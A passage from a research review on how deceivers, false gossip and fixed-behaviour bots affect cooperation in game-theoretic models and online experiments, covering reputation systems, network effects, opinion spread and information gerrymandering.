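| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Pool-hybrids | Yes | 13% | 60% |
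| Peer-hybrids | Yes | 77% | 16% |

Separate enforcers do badly because open defectors can invade a group of interrogators, and deceivers can invade a group of peer-punishers. Pool-hybrids guard against both, but they lose a fixed amount of payoff even when there is nobody to punish. Peer-hybrids lose very little once they are in the majority.

Sarkadi and colleagues recommend decentralised enforcement based on the peer-hybrid result. They compare it to Silk Road, an illegal online market where users could check what sellers had said before and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. However, the peer-hybrid result depends heavily on how players learn. When imitation was slightly less strict, peer-hybrids left 49% of the population free-riding and only 28% contributing. Even with strict imitation, the share of peer-hybrids varied widely between runs.

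It also depends on deceivers being fairly unskilled. Sarkadi and colleagues found that as deceivers' skill approaches 1, deception wins with or without peer-hybrids. By the formula above, a lone deceiver among 99 peer-hybrids does better than they do once his skill passes about 0.7. Fluent language models plausibly let more people deceive skillfully, though nobody has measured where real deceivers fall on this scale.

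Raising the penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever interrogators were present, but it increased overall cooperation only when hybrids were the enforcers. In the other games, open defectors could take the deceivers' place. For pool-hybrids, the penalty had to exceed 800 points, in a game where a contributor gives up 1 point. Raising the tax that funds enforcement backfired when nobody investigated deception, because contributors bore the tax and deceivers didn't.

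Two simplifications affect how the result applies to online communities. Interrogators never accuse an innocent person, although false accusations are a common tactic. A false contribution also neither adds to the pot nor takes from it, so the model leaves out the harm to people who act on false information.

### Lies about other people

Players in Kopp's model lie about past moves, and players in Sarkadi's lie about their own contributions. Indirect reciprocity is vulnerable to lies about third parties because it relies on people hearing who has helped and who hasn't.

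A simple calculation shows how many lies cooperation can withstand. Helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient a benefit b. People help anyone they believe to be a helper, and they know a person's reputation with probability q. A share L of reports are the opposite of the truth.

If Ana helps, a report about her is favourable with probability 1 − L. If she doesn't, it is favourable with probability L. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good report by 1 − 2L. It makes a difference only when the next person knows her reputation, so helping pays when

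q(1 − 2L)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.6, the left side is 1.8 when nobody lies. It falls to 1.44 when 10% of reports are false and to 1.08 at 20%. Once L passes about 0.22, the left side is below 1 and helping is no longer worthwhile. A community whose members post 70 reports, all honest, would reach that point if an operator added 20 false ones.

One-sided lying does less damage in this calculation. If false reports only smear helpers, or only praise people who don't help, the gain from helping is multiplied by 1 − L instead of 1 − 2L, and the limit rises to about 0.44. In practice, smears may be worse than false praise. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) points out that groups may exclude a cooperator whom they mistake for a cheat.

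### When honesty earns nothing

Almost all models and experiments on reputation assume that gossip is honest (*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, 2021). *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adds lying players to an existing model in which gossip could correct honest mistakes.

Each of the 100 players keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Between games, random pairs talk about a third person, and the listener adopts the speaker's opinion. Some speakers report truthfully, while others call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse every judgement. At the start, 80% of players are honest and 80% help only people with a good reputation.

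Számadó and colleagues tested four norms for judging behavior. Helping someone with a good reputation counts as good under all four, and refusing to help them counts as bad. The norms differ on how to judge people who deal with someone who has a bad reputation.

| Norm | Verdict on helping a person with a bad reputation | Verdict on refusing or punishing that person | Runs in which cooperation survived, out of 1,700 |
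|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-standing | Good | Good | 96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 89 |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | 2 |
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | 0 |

Cooperation counted as surviving if it was still above 5% after 10,000 generations, which is a lenient threshold. Starting with 90% honest players and 90% cooperators barely helped. Under the two norms that did best, a player who meets someone with a bad reputation is judged the same way whatever they do, so false information has fewer ways to distort judgements.

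Under stern-judging, a player can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation and still keep their own good reputation, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment. This makes false accusations more damaging. If liars persuade a community that Ben is a cheat, his neighbors can refuse to help him without penalty, and anyone who knows better and helps him gets a bad reputation too.

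In this model, speakers lose nothing by talking and gain nothing from either lying or telling the truth, so the share of liars drifts up and down by chance. Once it drifts high enough, people can't tell helpers from non-helpers, defectors take over, and cooperation collapses. An operator with a political or commercial reason to lie would raise the share deliberately and could presumably cause the same collapse faster.

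Számadó and colleagues argue that indirect reciprocity needs a separate mechanism to keep gossip honest, not that it is impossible. The listeners in their model are more gullible than most people, since they accept whatever the last speaker told them.

### Checking what others say

The most obvious remedy is to cross-check rumours. Számadó and colleagues describe an earlier model by Nakamaru and Kawata in which defectors spread good rumours about themselves. Conditional cooperators could resist these defectors if players interacted often enough to compare rumours with experience. It also helped if players passed on a good rumour only when their own experience supported it.

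Comparing several reports can also help. If 22% of reports are false and Ana believes the majority of three independent ones, her chance of being wrong falls to about 12%. According to *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021), people give more credit to gossip from several independent sources. Coordinated accounts can exploit this habit because one operator can write all three reports.

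In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied software agents that learn by trial and error and average their opinions of others with those of everyone within a certain distance. Sharing opinions this way encouraged cooperation in both games they tested. But their agents report their opinions honestly, and averaging offers limited protection against agents that lie. If seven honest agents rate Ana at +1 and three fake ones rate her at −1, her average falls from 1 to 0.4, and everyone in range receives the distorted figure.

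Agents that reason about what they hear may do better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play a helping game in which the same pair never meets twice. After each turn, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. In theory, cooperation can last if the game has no known end and players value future payoffs highly enough, but universal defection can last too. The four reasoning models in the study never cooperated without these messages, but cooperated between 69% and 100% of the time with them.

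Zhu and colleagues then added two colluding attackers, who always defected, praised each other and smeared everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. They discounted accusations that didn't fit their own experience and stopped helping the attackers. This is encouraging, but two attackers are a small campaign. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the regular agents lost, because they could out-earn the attackers even if the attack had made everyone poorer.

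An experiment with people was less encouraging. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021), 234 students played a prisoner's dilemma and sent each other gossip. Students earned more if they had a better reputation than five rivals, which gave them a reason to smear those rivals. Their gossip about rivals was more negative.

Some students could ask for a second opinion about the same person. Others could reply to gossip with gossip of their own, which might build a bond between the two gossipers. Cooperation averaged 30.9% with second opinions and 40.3% with replies, compared with 41.8% when students had neither option. Each condition had only four sessions, so the exact differences are uncertain, but neither defence appeared to increase cooperation.

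Cross-checking may have failed partly because it used up opportunities to learn about other people. In the control condition, the second message could be about someone new. In the earlier calculation, a second opinion can lower L but also q. With b = 3 and c = 1, halving L from 0.2 to 0.1 would make matters worse if q also fell from 0.6 to 0.4, because q(1 − 2L)b would drop from 1.08 to 0.96, which is below c.

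People have other defences against false gossip in everyday life. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021) reports that they suspect gossip is false when they know the speaker and the target are in conflict. Speakers also take a risk, according to *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (2021), because the target may find out who spread the gossip. Fake accounts would probably weaken both defences, since they hide the operator's motives and the operator can abandon them when someone complains.

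### Making falsehood more expensive

If checking is unreliable, the alternative is to change what liars gain. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models AI companies that choose between true and false output, users who decide whether to rely on it, and a regulator that decides whether to act. The model measures whether companies produce true information but doesn't cover cooperation between users.

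Truthful companies, users who rely on them and an active regulator form a stable combination under three conditions. One concerns the companies:

F(1 + α) + L₁ + R₁ > C₁.

Here F is the reward for true information and αF is the fine for false information. L₁ is the damage to a company's reputation when users rely on false information, R₁ is the revenue when they rely on true information, and C₁ is the cost of producing true information. The other conditions are that using true information is worthwhile for users and regulating is worthwhile for the regulator.

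In one set of simulations, C₁ was 10, L₁ and R₁ were 3 each, and F was 2. With a fine equal to the reward, the left side was 4 + 6 = 10, which wasn't enough, and companies produced false information. With a fine ten times the reward, the left side rose to 22 + 6 = 28, and companies produced true information.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can work alone, but their equations allow exceptions. Truthful production can be stable without a regulator if revenue and reputational damage together exceed C₁. It can also be stable when users don't rely on the output at all, if the reward and the fine are large enough. Whether a combination of measures is necessary therefore depends on the parameter values, which Li and colleagues didn't estimate from real companies.

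Users don't necessarily discipline companies that produce falsehoods. In the model, they keep relying on false output whenever going without AI information would leave them worse off than using it and suffering from its errors.

Fines and reputational damage also work only against a company that people can identify. The anonymous operator of a bot network has no public reputation to protect and may be out of a regulator's reach. For such an operator, the relevant cost is closer to the one in Kopp's simulation, which is the cost of producing and posting each additional lie. Platforms could raise that cost by making new accounts harder to create, even if they couldn't tell which posts were false.

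## Models in which bots never change their behaviour

In Kopp's and Sarkadi's simulations, deceivers become rarer when lying no longer benefits them, but the operator of a real bot network can keep it running at a loss. Modellers represent such bots as committed agents, whose behaviour or opinion stays fixed.

Models with agents that never change their behaviour existed before researchers used them to study bots. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, took the idea from models of opinion, in which a few stubborn voters can win over everybody else, and applied it to social dilemmas. His examples of committed cooperators were people in military service, team sports and perhaps charity campaigns. Bots fit the assumption of fixed behaviour better than people do, since a simple script does not respond to its payoffs. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party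 bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, note that an operator can also control bots closely and add more of them at will. The assumption fits accounts run by language models less well, because they can adjust to the replies they get.

Most of the cooperation models below are about how a few helpful bots could make people cooperate, so their implications for hostile bots often have to be worked out separately.

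### Why bots can leave the incentives unchanged

In the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives up c to give the other player b. In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share q of all players, including both people and bots, cooperates, a cooperator earns qb − c on average and a defector earns qb. The cooperator therefore earns c less than the defector, whatever q is and however many bots there are.

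With b = 3, c = 1 and 90% of people cooperating, the averages are:

| Bots | Share of all players who cooperate | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 30% of players, always defecting | 63% | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 30% of players, always cooperating | 93% | 1.79 | 2.79 |

Defecting bots lower everyone's payoff in this illustration, but they give nobody a new reason to defect. In a large population playing the donation game, the payoff equations in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) and *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) both reduce to the same constant gap between defectors' and cooperators' payoffs as in the illustration.

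Bots with fixed behaviour can change what people do only if people copy the bots, the network gives different players different neighbours, or the gain from cooperating depends on how many others cooperate.

### When people copy bots

In Masuda's well-mixed population, a player who updates chooses whom to copy with probability proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff. When w is small, payoffs barely affect this choice, so a bot that always cooperates is one more cooperator to copy.

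Masuda set the reward at 1, the temptation at T, and the other two payoffs at zero. With y committed cooperators for every ordinary player, everyone ends up cooperating if

T ≤ 1 + y/w.

With five committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players, T can be as high as 1.5 if w = 0.1, but only 1.05 if w = 1. The results changed little when the committed players cooperated 90% of the time rather than always.

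These payoffs are lenient on cooperators, who lose nothing when they meet a defector. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the same equations give a higher requirement of about nine committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players at w = 0.1. It is also unclear how weakly real people respond to payoffs. Masuda cites an experiment in which participants failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time, but he accepts that the same experiment is evidence against very small values of w.

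Booker and colleagues used another common update rule, the Fermi rule. A player compares herself with someone chosen at random and copies that person with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (their payoff − hers))).

The larger β is, the more closely people follow payoffs. Booker and colleagues call a bot that always cooperates a Samaritan. In a large well-mixed donation game, their equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating once Samaritans exceed a share 1 − e^(−βc) of all players. (The shortened formula in their preprint doesn't follow from the longer one before it, so this threshold comes from the longer one.) With c = 1:

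| β | Chance that a defector copies a cooperator who earns 1 point less | Samaritan share needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% |

A few helpful bots can therefore greatly change the behaviour of a population whose members give little weight to payoffs, but they have almost no effect when members follow payoffs closely.

The second kind of bot, the Discriminatory bot, cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Its action depends on its partner, so it can change the incentives, but it isn't committed in the strict sense. If such bots make up a share α of players, cooperating earns αb − c more than defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating is the better choice once the bots exceed a third of the population. But nobody learns to cooperate by copying them, since each one mirrors its partner. In calculations for 100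 people, Samaritans did better when β was low and Discriminatory bots did better when it was high.

Booker and colleagues also ran simulations on a square grid with four neighbours per player and on a scale-free network, in which a few accounts have very many connections. Samaritans again produced high cooperation at β = 0.1 and only just prevented total defection when β was high. The scale-free results are preliminary. The paper came out of a five-day workshop, and the researchers placed the bots at random instead of in the best-connected positions.

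The copying effect should carry over to hostile bots, but in this game they have little to destroy. People in a large well-mixed population end up defecting anyway, so a bot that always defects only gets them there faster. It matters more in a community that something else keeps cooperative. Suppose a few dedicated volunteers always cooperate and everyone else copies at random. A simple extension of Masuda's equations then gives the share of ordinary members who cooperate as

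volunteers / (volunteers + defecting bots).

With five volunteers and no bots, everyone eventually cooperates. With five bots, cooperation falls to a half on average, and with 20 bots it falls to a fifth. These figures would be even lower if agents considered payoffs at all.

These results all depend on people copying bots. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) makes the same assumption, allowing a person to copy any player in the same role, human or AI. Yet people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), and they may also be less willing to copy one. This problem does not arise with covert bots, because people do not know they are artificial.

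### Bots with fixed neighbours

Cooperative bots can reduce cooperation on a network. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) modelled bots on a grid where each player has eight neighbours and follows the Fermi rule. The reward was 1, the punishment payoff 0, the temptation 1 + r and the sucker's payoff −r. Nine in ten bots always cooperated and the rest always defected.

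When people followed payoffs closely, these mostly helpful bots lowered cooperation wherever r was below about 0.13, where clusters of cooperators could have survived without bots. Above that value, they raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when half of all players were bots. In a well-mixed population where people followed payoffs just as closely, large numbers of these bots raised cooperation, but the gain shrank quickly as r rose. The gain disappeared when people followed payoffs about ten times as closely.

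A likely reason is that a defector can keep exploiting a bot that always cooperates. He stops gaining from ordinary cooperators when they start defecting too, but a neighbouring bot still gives him 1 + r every round. His payoff stays high, so his neighbours copy him. The result reversed, and bots almost always helped, when Si and colleagues gave each person a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed choice and based payoffs on the actions people actually took.

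Cardillo and Masuda got a more encouraging result from networks with hubs. In a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, an average of six neighbours and the Fermi rule (β = 10), cooperation rose noticeably once committed cooperators passed about 25% of players on a network with very uneven numbers of connections, but not on networks where everyone had a similar number. The committed cooperators' position in the network probably explains some of this difference. In a model of groups choosing the best of several options, Carletti (2024), in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, found that committed agents had much more influence at hubs than elsewhere, but only marginal influence when the other members used more demanding methods to weigh social information.

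The cluster argument from Meng's model is a better guide to the effect of a hostile bot on a grid. Suppose nobody moves, everyone copies the best-paid neighbour, and a bot that always defects sits in the middle of a large cluster of cooperators. With four neighbours and a temptation to defect of b = 1.2, the bot earns 4.8 and an undisturbed cooperator earns 4, so one of the bot's neighbours copies it. That cuts the bot's earnings to 3.7. The three remaining neighbours can still see cooperators who earn 4, so they keep cooperating. With b = 1.4, the bot still earns 4.3 after the first conversion, and defection continues to spread. The same bot can therefore convert a single neighbour or start a collapse of cooperation, depending on how tempting defection already was.

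### Bots that fine or reward everyone

Some bots influence a game without playing it, for example by boosting or burying posts. He and colleagues modelled these third-party bots as accounts that raise or lower every neighbour's payoff by a fixed amount, however the neighbour behaves. The people in the model played the same prisoner's dilemma as in Si's model and copied each other by the Fermi rule, with differences in payoff strongly affecting the chance of copying.

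In a well-mixed population, everyone gets the same bonus or fine, so it cancels out and people defect. On a grid of 10,000 sites with eight neighbours each, 58% of people cooperated when r = 0.05 and there were no bots. When bots that fined each neighbour a full point took up 10% of the sites, cooperation unexpectedly stayed high.

Most isolated cooperators disappeared early in each run, leaving a few clusters of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Most bots therefore had defectors around them, so the fines mainly reduced defectors' income even though they applied equally to cooperators. This allowed the clusters to expand. Large bonuses had the opposite effect because they subsidised the same defectors, and cooperation ended up below 58%.

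In a stronger dilemma, with r = 0.14, cooperation collapsed without bots. It stayed high only with a moderate number of bots and mild fines, below about 0.28 points. Bots failed to sustain it when there were too few to protect the clusters or so many that they cut people off from one another.

In He and colleagues' model, average payoffs fell as bots were added, even where cooperation stayed high. Someone surrounded by eight cooperators earns 8 points. If a bot that fines her 1 point replaces one of them, she earns 7 − 1 = 6.

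A swarm of hostile bots that harasses everybody equally could raise the rate of cooperation in a networked community while leaving its members worse off, so the cooperation rate alone is a poor measure of harm. An operator who wanted to destroy cooperation would do better to harass only the cooperators, which would increase the advantage of defecting even in a well-mixed population.

### When a norm needs most people to follow it

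The constant gap of c disappears if cooperating pays only when enough others do it. Suppose a norm holds while at least a share x\* of visible players cooperate. If a share h of the humans cooperate, and bots that always defect make up a share s of all players, the norm survives as long as

h(1 − s) ≥ x\*.

With x\* = 0.8 and h = 0.9, the visible share of cooperators falls below x\* once s exceeds 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%. In a community of 100 people, 90 of whom cooperate, adding 12 bots leaves that share just above 80%, and adding a 13th brings it below 80%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured x\* for a real online community.

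If members judge by posts instead of accounts, and each bot posts ten times as often as a person, bots need to be only about 1.2% of accounts to break the norm. When the threshold is high, restoring a norm takes far more bots than breaking it. If only 70% of people cooperate, always-cooperating bots would have to make up a third of all players to raise the visible share of cooperation to 80%.

A stag hunt produces the same kind of threshold from payoffs alone. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector earns 0.5. Cooperating then earns more on average than defecting only if more than 80% of the players one meets cooperate.

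Cardillo and Masuda found a tipping point in their stag hunt, which used different payoffs. In a well-mixed population of 10,000 under the Fermi rule, ordinary players almost all defected until committed cooperators reached about 15% of the population, and then almost all cooperated. The same increase had little effect in their prisoner's dilemma. Fewer committed cooperators were needed when players responded less strongly to payoffs. In their calculations for an infinite population, reducing β from 10 to 1 cut the number needed from about 40 per 100 ordinary players to about eight. The results also depended on the rule, since they report a critical mass in every game under replicator dynamics, a different way of modelling how successful strategies spread.

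The stag hunt results apply to hostile bots better than any of the others. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable in a stag hunt, so committed defectors should be able to tip a cooperative population into defection, though the number required will depend on the payoffs. Researchers studying online cooperation should therefore identify which game a community is playing before they count its bots.

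### Why a quiet bot may spread a view further

Members can't see everyone, so a norm depends on the majority that each of them perceives. Opinion models with committed agents address this directly. They measure how a view spreads, not cooperation, but conditional cooperators may act on the majority they come to perceive.

*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) models 144 people on a ring, each tied to the 12 nearest others. Each person holds three beliefs, and each belief can take one of three values. At each step, someone sends a neighbour a message about a belief on which they differ, and the neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they already have in common. People who agree on two of the three beliefs persuade each other two times in three, and people who agree on none never do. One bot is tied to a random set of people. Its beliefs never change,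 and one of them is a belief that nobody else starts with.

In the model, a bot that talks to as many people as possible, as often as possible, spreads its beliefs less effectively than a quieter one. A very active bot converts its contacts on all three beliefs, after which they have too little in common with their friends to persuade them. A quieter bot changes one belief at a time, so its contacts stay similar enough to their friends to pass that belief on. Friends who share the belief also reinforce it in those contacts. Without this reinforcement, a very active bot could end up with fewer converts even among its own contacts.

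Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's activity and number of connections over 2,500 runs. In one comparison, more connections raised the share persuaded among direct contacts from 5% to 73% and cut the share among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These appear to be shares of the whole population. If so, they exaggerate the contrast, because a bot connected to nearly everyone has hardly any indirect contacts left. The overall spread is more informative, and their simplest regression estimates it at about 90% for the least active and least connected bot and 51% for the most active and most connected one.

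Weak bots did better, but strong bots still reached half the population. The pattern held when people broadcast each message to all their contacts, and when Keijzer and Mäs rewired the ring network at random. The figures are high for every kind of bot partly because the model has no fact-checkers and no rival bot with a fixed opposing view.

A bot with few ties can also fail completely if those ties are in the wrong place. In *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), a simulation of influence operations, bots embedded in the network converted most of its users, while bots that started on the fringes converted only other users on the fringes. This is compatible with Keijzer and Mäs's model because they tie their bot to random people, so even a poorly connected bot usually has a path to the middle of the community.

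### When people who feel outnumbered fall silent

Bots can change which opinion appears to be in the majority without persuading anyone. According to spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their view look rarer and leads more of them to stay silent.

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of such bots on opinion in networks. In a highly polarised population, bots making up only 2–4% of participants could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. Without manipulation, the most central participant's view became the consensus 60–70% of the time. An evenly split population is the easiest to tip, so the 2–4% figure shouldn't be applied to a community where nine people in ten agree.

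The process could still weaken a cooperative norm like the one above. If ten defecting bots join a network of 90 cooperators and ten defectors, the visible share of cooperation is 82%. If 20 of the cooperators then stop posting about what they do, the share falls to 78%, below the threshold, even though no one has stopped cooperating.

Cabrera, in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, found that more connections between communities made such a spiral more likely to spread across the whole network, while having many small communities helped minority views survive. Public and private opinion can also differ for a long time. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) describes one simulation in which a vocal minority dominates public discussion, and another in which people come to agree privately while their public positions still differ. The same techniques could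 also be used for good. *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026) models a society in which useful bots try to stop conspiracy theories from becoming the majority view.

The structure of a network can mislead people even when nobody stays silent. Suppose ten users all follow the same three accounts, and two of the three boast about cheating. Each user sees a majority of cheats, although only two of the 13 accounts are cheats. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* reports that this kind of error is most common where well-connected accounts are linked to poorly connected ones.

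### Information gerrymandering

A party can distort what people see even if every account has the same number of followers. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) named this distortion after gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

Suppose there are 12 yellow and 12 purple voters. Each voter sees the voting intentions of six others, and six others see theirs, so each colour accounts for 72 of the 144 views. That is still true if 18 voters each see four yellows and two purples and the other six see only purples. But three quarters of the voters then see a yellow majority, because half of the purple views are wasted on the six who needed no persuading.

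Stewart and colleagues tested the idea with 2,520 people recruited online. Each game had 24 players in two equal parties and lasted four minutes. During the game, players watched a poll of the people visible to them and could change their intended vote. If a party got more than 60% of the final vote, its members earned 2 and the other party's members earned 0.5. If neither did, nobody earned anything. Players therefore had a reason to vote for the other party when their own couldn't win.

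In some games, bots replaced some of the people and always declared support for their own party. The researchers fitted a model of voter behaviour to games with a balanced network and used it to predict results in the other conditions.

| Condition | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 48% (no party favoured) | 55% |
| Network favours one party | 57% | 45% |
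| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | 51% (no party favoured) | 15% |
| Bots placed for both parties | 50% (no party favoured) | 0% |

The bots moved the vote a few points toward their party, but that party did not win significantly more often than its rival. Their larger effect was to stop the group from agreeing. When both sides had bots, every game ended in deadlock and nobody earned anything.

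This experiment is the strongest evidence in the section, because real people lost money by failing to compromise. It also has the structure of a social dilemma, since each party gains by distorting what people see but both lose if both do it. However, the bots changed what people saw and also took up places that could have gone to people willing to switch. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, so some of the deadlock may simply reflect the number of players who would never give way.

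Stewart and colleagues also found lopsided influence in six of eight European legislative chambers and in online discussion before US elections. In their model, imbalances that large could shift votes by over ten percentage points. The findings don't show that bots or deliberate planning caused the imbalances.

### Sharing false news as the uncooperative act

A few models treat spreading falsehoods as the bad behaviour. In *Containing misinformation*, people on a network share a true story, share a false one, or sanction those who share the false one, for example by debunking or flagging their posts. Each person's reward depends on their neighbours' behaviour, and people who share a story can get approval from like-minded followers.

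Suppose each neighbour on the same side is worth 1 point, and each sanctioner takes 1.5 points from a neighbour who shares the false story. Sanctioners also count as supporters of the true story. Someone with three false-sharing neighbours and one sanctioner gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points by sharing the false story and 1 by sharing the true one, so he keeps sharing the false one. With two of each, he gets 2 − 3 = −1 from the false story and 2 from the true one, so he switches. Someone in the middle of a group of believers in the false story has no sanctioners as neighbours. Scattered critics may therefore achieve little against a tight group, just as scattered defectors may fail to break up a cluster of cooperators.

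However, this is more a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma. People give nothing up by sharing the true story when their friends believe it, so the model describes how falsehood spreads but can't show whether people would make sacrifices for each other.

The model in *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) is closer to a repeated game, in which a source sends out true or fake stories and readers choose whether to engage with each one. *The Value of Information Searching against Fake News* describes rumours as a form of cheating, and people in its model weigh the value of searching for the truth against the harm from believing a rumour. Checking then looks rather like a public good, because if one person's effort stops a rumour, everyone she would have told benefits and has less reason to check.

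### What it costs to distrust everyone

People who know that some accounts lie, but not which ones, can discount everything they hear. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulates communities of 64 members who all share their findings and must work out whether a new option is better than an old one that succeeds half the time. The new option is better by only a tenth of a percentage point. Members who think it is better try it 64 times per step and report the results.

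Some members are disinformants, who report every success as a failure and vice versa. The others know how many members are reliable but not which ones. They either trust every report fully or weight each one by the share of members who are reliable. If only a quarter are reliable, a report that would raise a member's confidence from 50% to 60% if fully trusted raises it to roughly 52.5% when weighted this way.

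Ball and colleagues ran each setting 500 times. The table shows how often communities that reached agreement were right, and how many steps the correct ones took on average.

| Reliable members | Right, if they trust everyone | Right, if they discount everyone | Steps, if they trust everyone | Steps, if they discount everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 416 | 416 |
| 75% | 87.2% | 97.6% | 890 | 497 |
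| 50% | 39.8% | 98.4% | 2,123 | 808 |
| 25% | 1.8% | 93.8% | 889 | 1,545 |

General distrust protected accuracy very well but slowed agreement. Compared with a community that had no liars, communities took about a fifth longer to agree on the truth when 75% of members were reliable, nearly twice as long when 50% were, and almost four times as long when 25% were.

The paper concludes that discounting is more accurate than trusting but usually slower. Its averages show discounting to be slower only at 25% reliability, where the average for trusting communities comes from just nine runs that reached the truth. When a moderate number of members deliberately reported reversed results, discounting was both more accurate and faster. When the unreliable members reported random results instead, average times were again longer with discounting only at 25% reliability, although the median run was also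 slightly slower with discounting at milder levels of unreliability.

Unlike real users, these agents know exactly how common liars are. That knowledge would help them less against a few well-connected liars. On a network built from the emails of 1,005 people at a European research institution, Ball and colleagues turned the ten best-connected members into disinformants. The typical time for average confidence in the truth to reach 70% rose by 60%. Discounting information by the overall level of reliability would hardly have helped, since 99% of members were still honest.

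Members who overestimate the number of liars discount honest reports and so learn more slowly. In a community that depends on reputation, they also weaken the incentive to help. In the earlier calculation for indirect reciprocity, people knew someone's reputation 60% of the time, and the expected return on helping was well above its cost when nobody lied. If people ignore 45% of the reports they hear because they suspect bots, they know the reputation only 33% of the time. The expected return on helping then falls to 0.33 × 3 = 0.99, just below the cost of 1, even if every report is true.

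## Experiments with hidden artificial players

The effect of a bot with fixed behaviour depends on how people respond to it, which modellers have to assume. Experimenters can measure that response by secretly adding such bots to games that people play for money. Only one of the experiments with people described below includes false information, in the form of misleading ratings left by some of the bots. The others measure cooperation or sharing without it. None of the experiments measures how far a false story spreads.

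### One planted player among five neighbours

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran 113 games with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The main games were a version of the public goods game in which 24 players each had the same five neighbours for ten rounds. Every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each of the five neighbours.

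In 30 of these games, a computer played four of the 24 positions. It gave all 10 points every round in 13 games, and nothing in the other 17. Suri and Watts placed the computer players so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. They didn't tell participants that a neighbour might be a computer. As they acknowledge, experimental economists reject this kind of deception in principle, while psychologists accept it if the benefit of the research outweighs the harm. That disagreement may be one reason such experiments are uncommon.

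People gave more when the artificial players gave everything and less when those players gave nothing. People were as likely to lower their contributions in response to a low contributor as to raise them in response to a high one.

Suri and Watts measured the positive effect as a return on investment. They divided the extra points that the 20 people gave by the extra points that the planted cooperators gave, both relative to games with only human players. The return ranged from 0.80 to 1.38 across five network layouts and was at least 1.00 in four of them.

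With five people for each planted player, a return of 1 means each person gave an extra 0.2 points for every extra point the planted neighbour gave. That figure ranges from 0.16 to 0.28. If a planted cooperator gave 5 points more than a typical person would have, each neighbour gave roughly one extra point.

That response is weaker than exact matching would produce. If everyone had given the average of what their five neighbours gave in the previous round, as in the earlier four-person example, the figure over ten rounds would have been about 0.55. When a bot gives nothing, contributions in real groups should therefore decline more slowly than in that example.

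A planted defector could still do substantial harm. Suppose people respond to it as strongly as they do to a planted cooperator, and a typical person in its place would have given 5 points a round. The defector then withholds those 5 points, and its five neighbours together withhold about 5 more.

The layouts ranged from four separate groups of six to a network with random links. In 23 games with only human players, the layout made no significant difference to contributions, even though many models predict that tight clusters protect cooperation. Suri and Watts explain that connected neighbours reinforce each other's defection as well as their cooperation. Their game doesn't directly test models like Meng's, because players didn't see their neighbours' earnings and so couldn't copy the highest earner.

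### Why the effect stopped at direct neighbours

In 20 further games, Suri and Watts put the four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs. Some people now had two planted neighbours, and others were two steps away from the nearest planted cooperator. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in human-only games, but they should have given more if cooperation passed from person to person.

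People with two planted neighbours gave more than people with none but, unexpectedly, less than people with one had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suggest that too many unconditional givers tempt others to free-ride. An operator who wanted to encourage cooperation would therefore do better to spread bots out than to concentrate them.

A weak response at each step may be enough to explain why the effect didn't spread beyond the bots' neighbours. If a bot giving 5 extra points leads its neighbour to give 1 more, that extra point would lead the next person to give only about 0.2 more. Such a small change could easily go undetected in twenty games.

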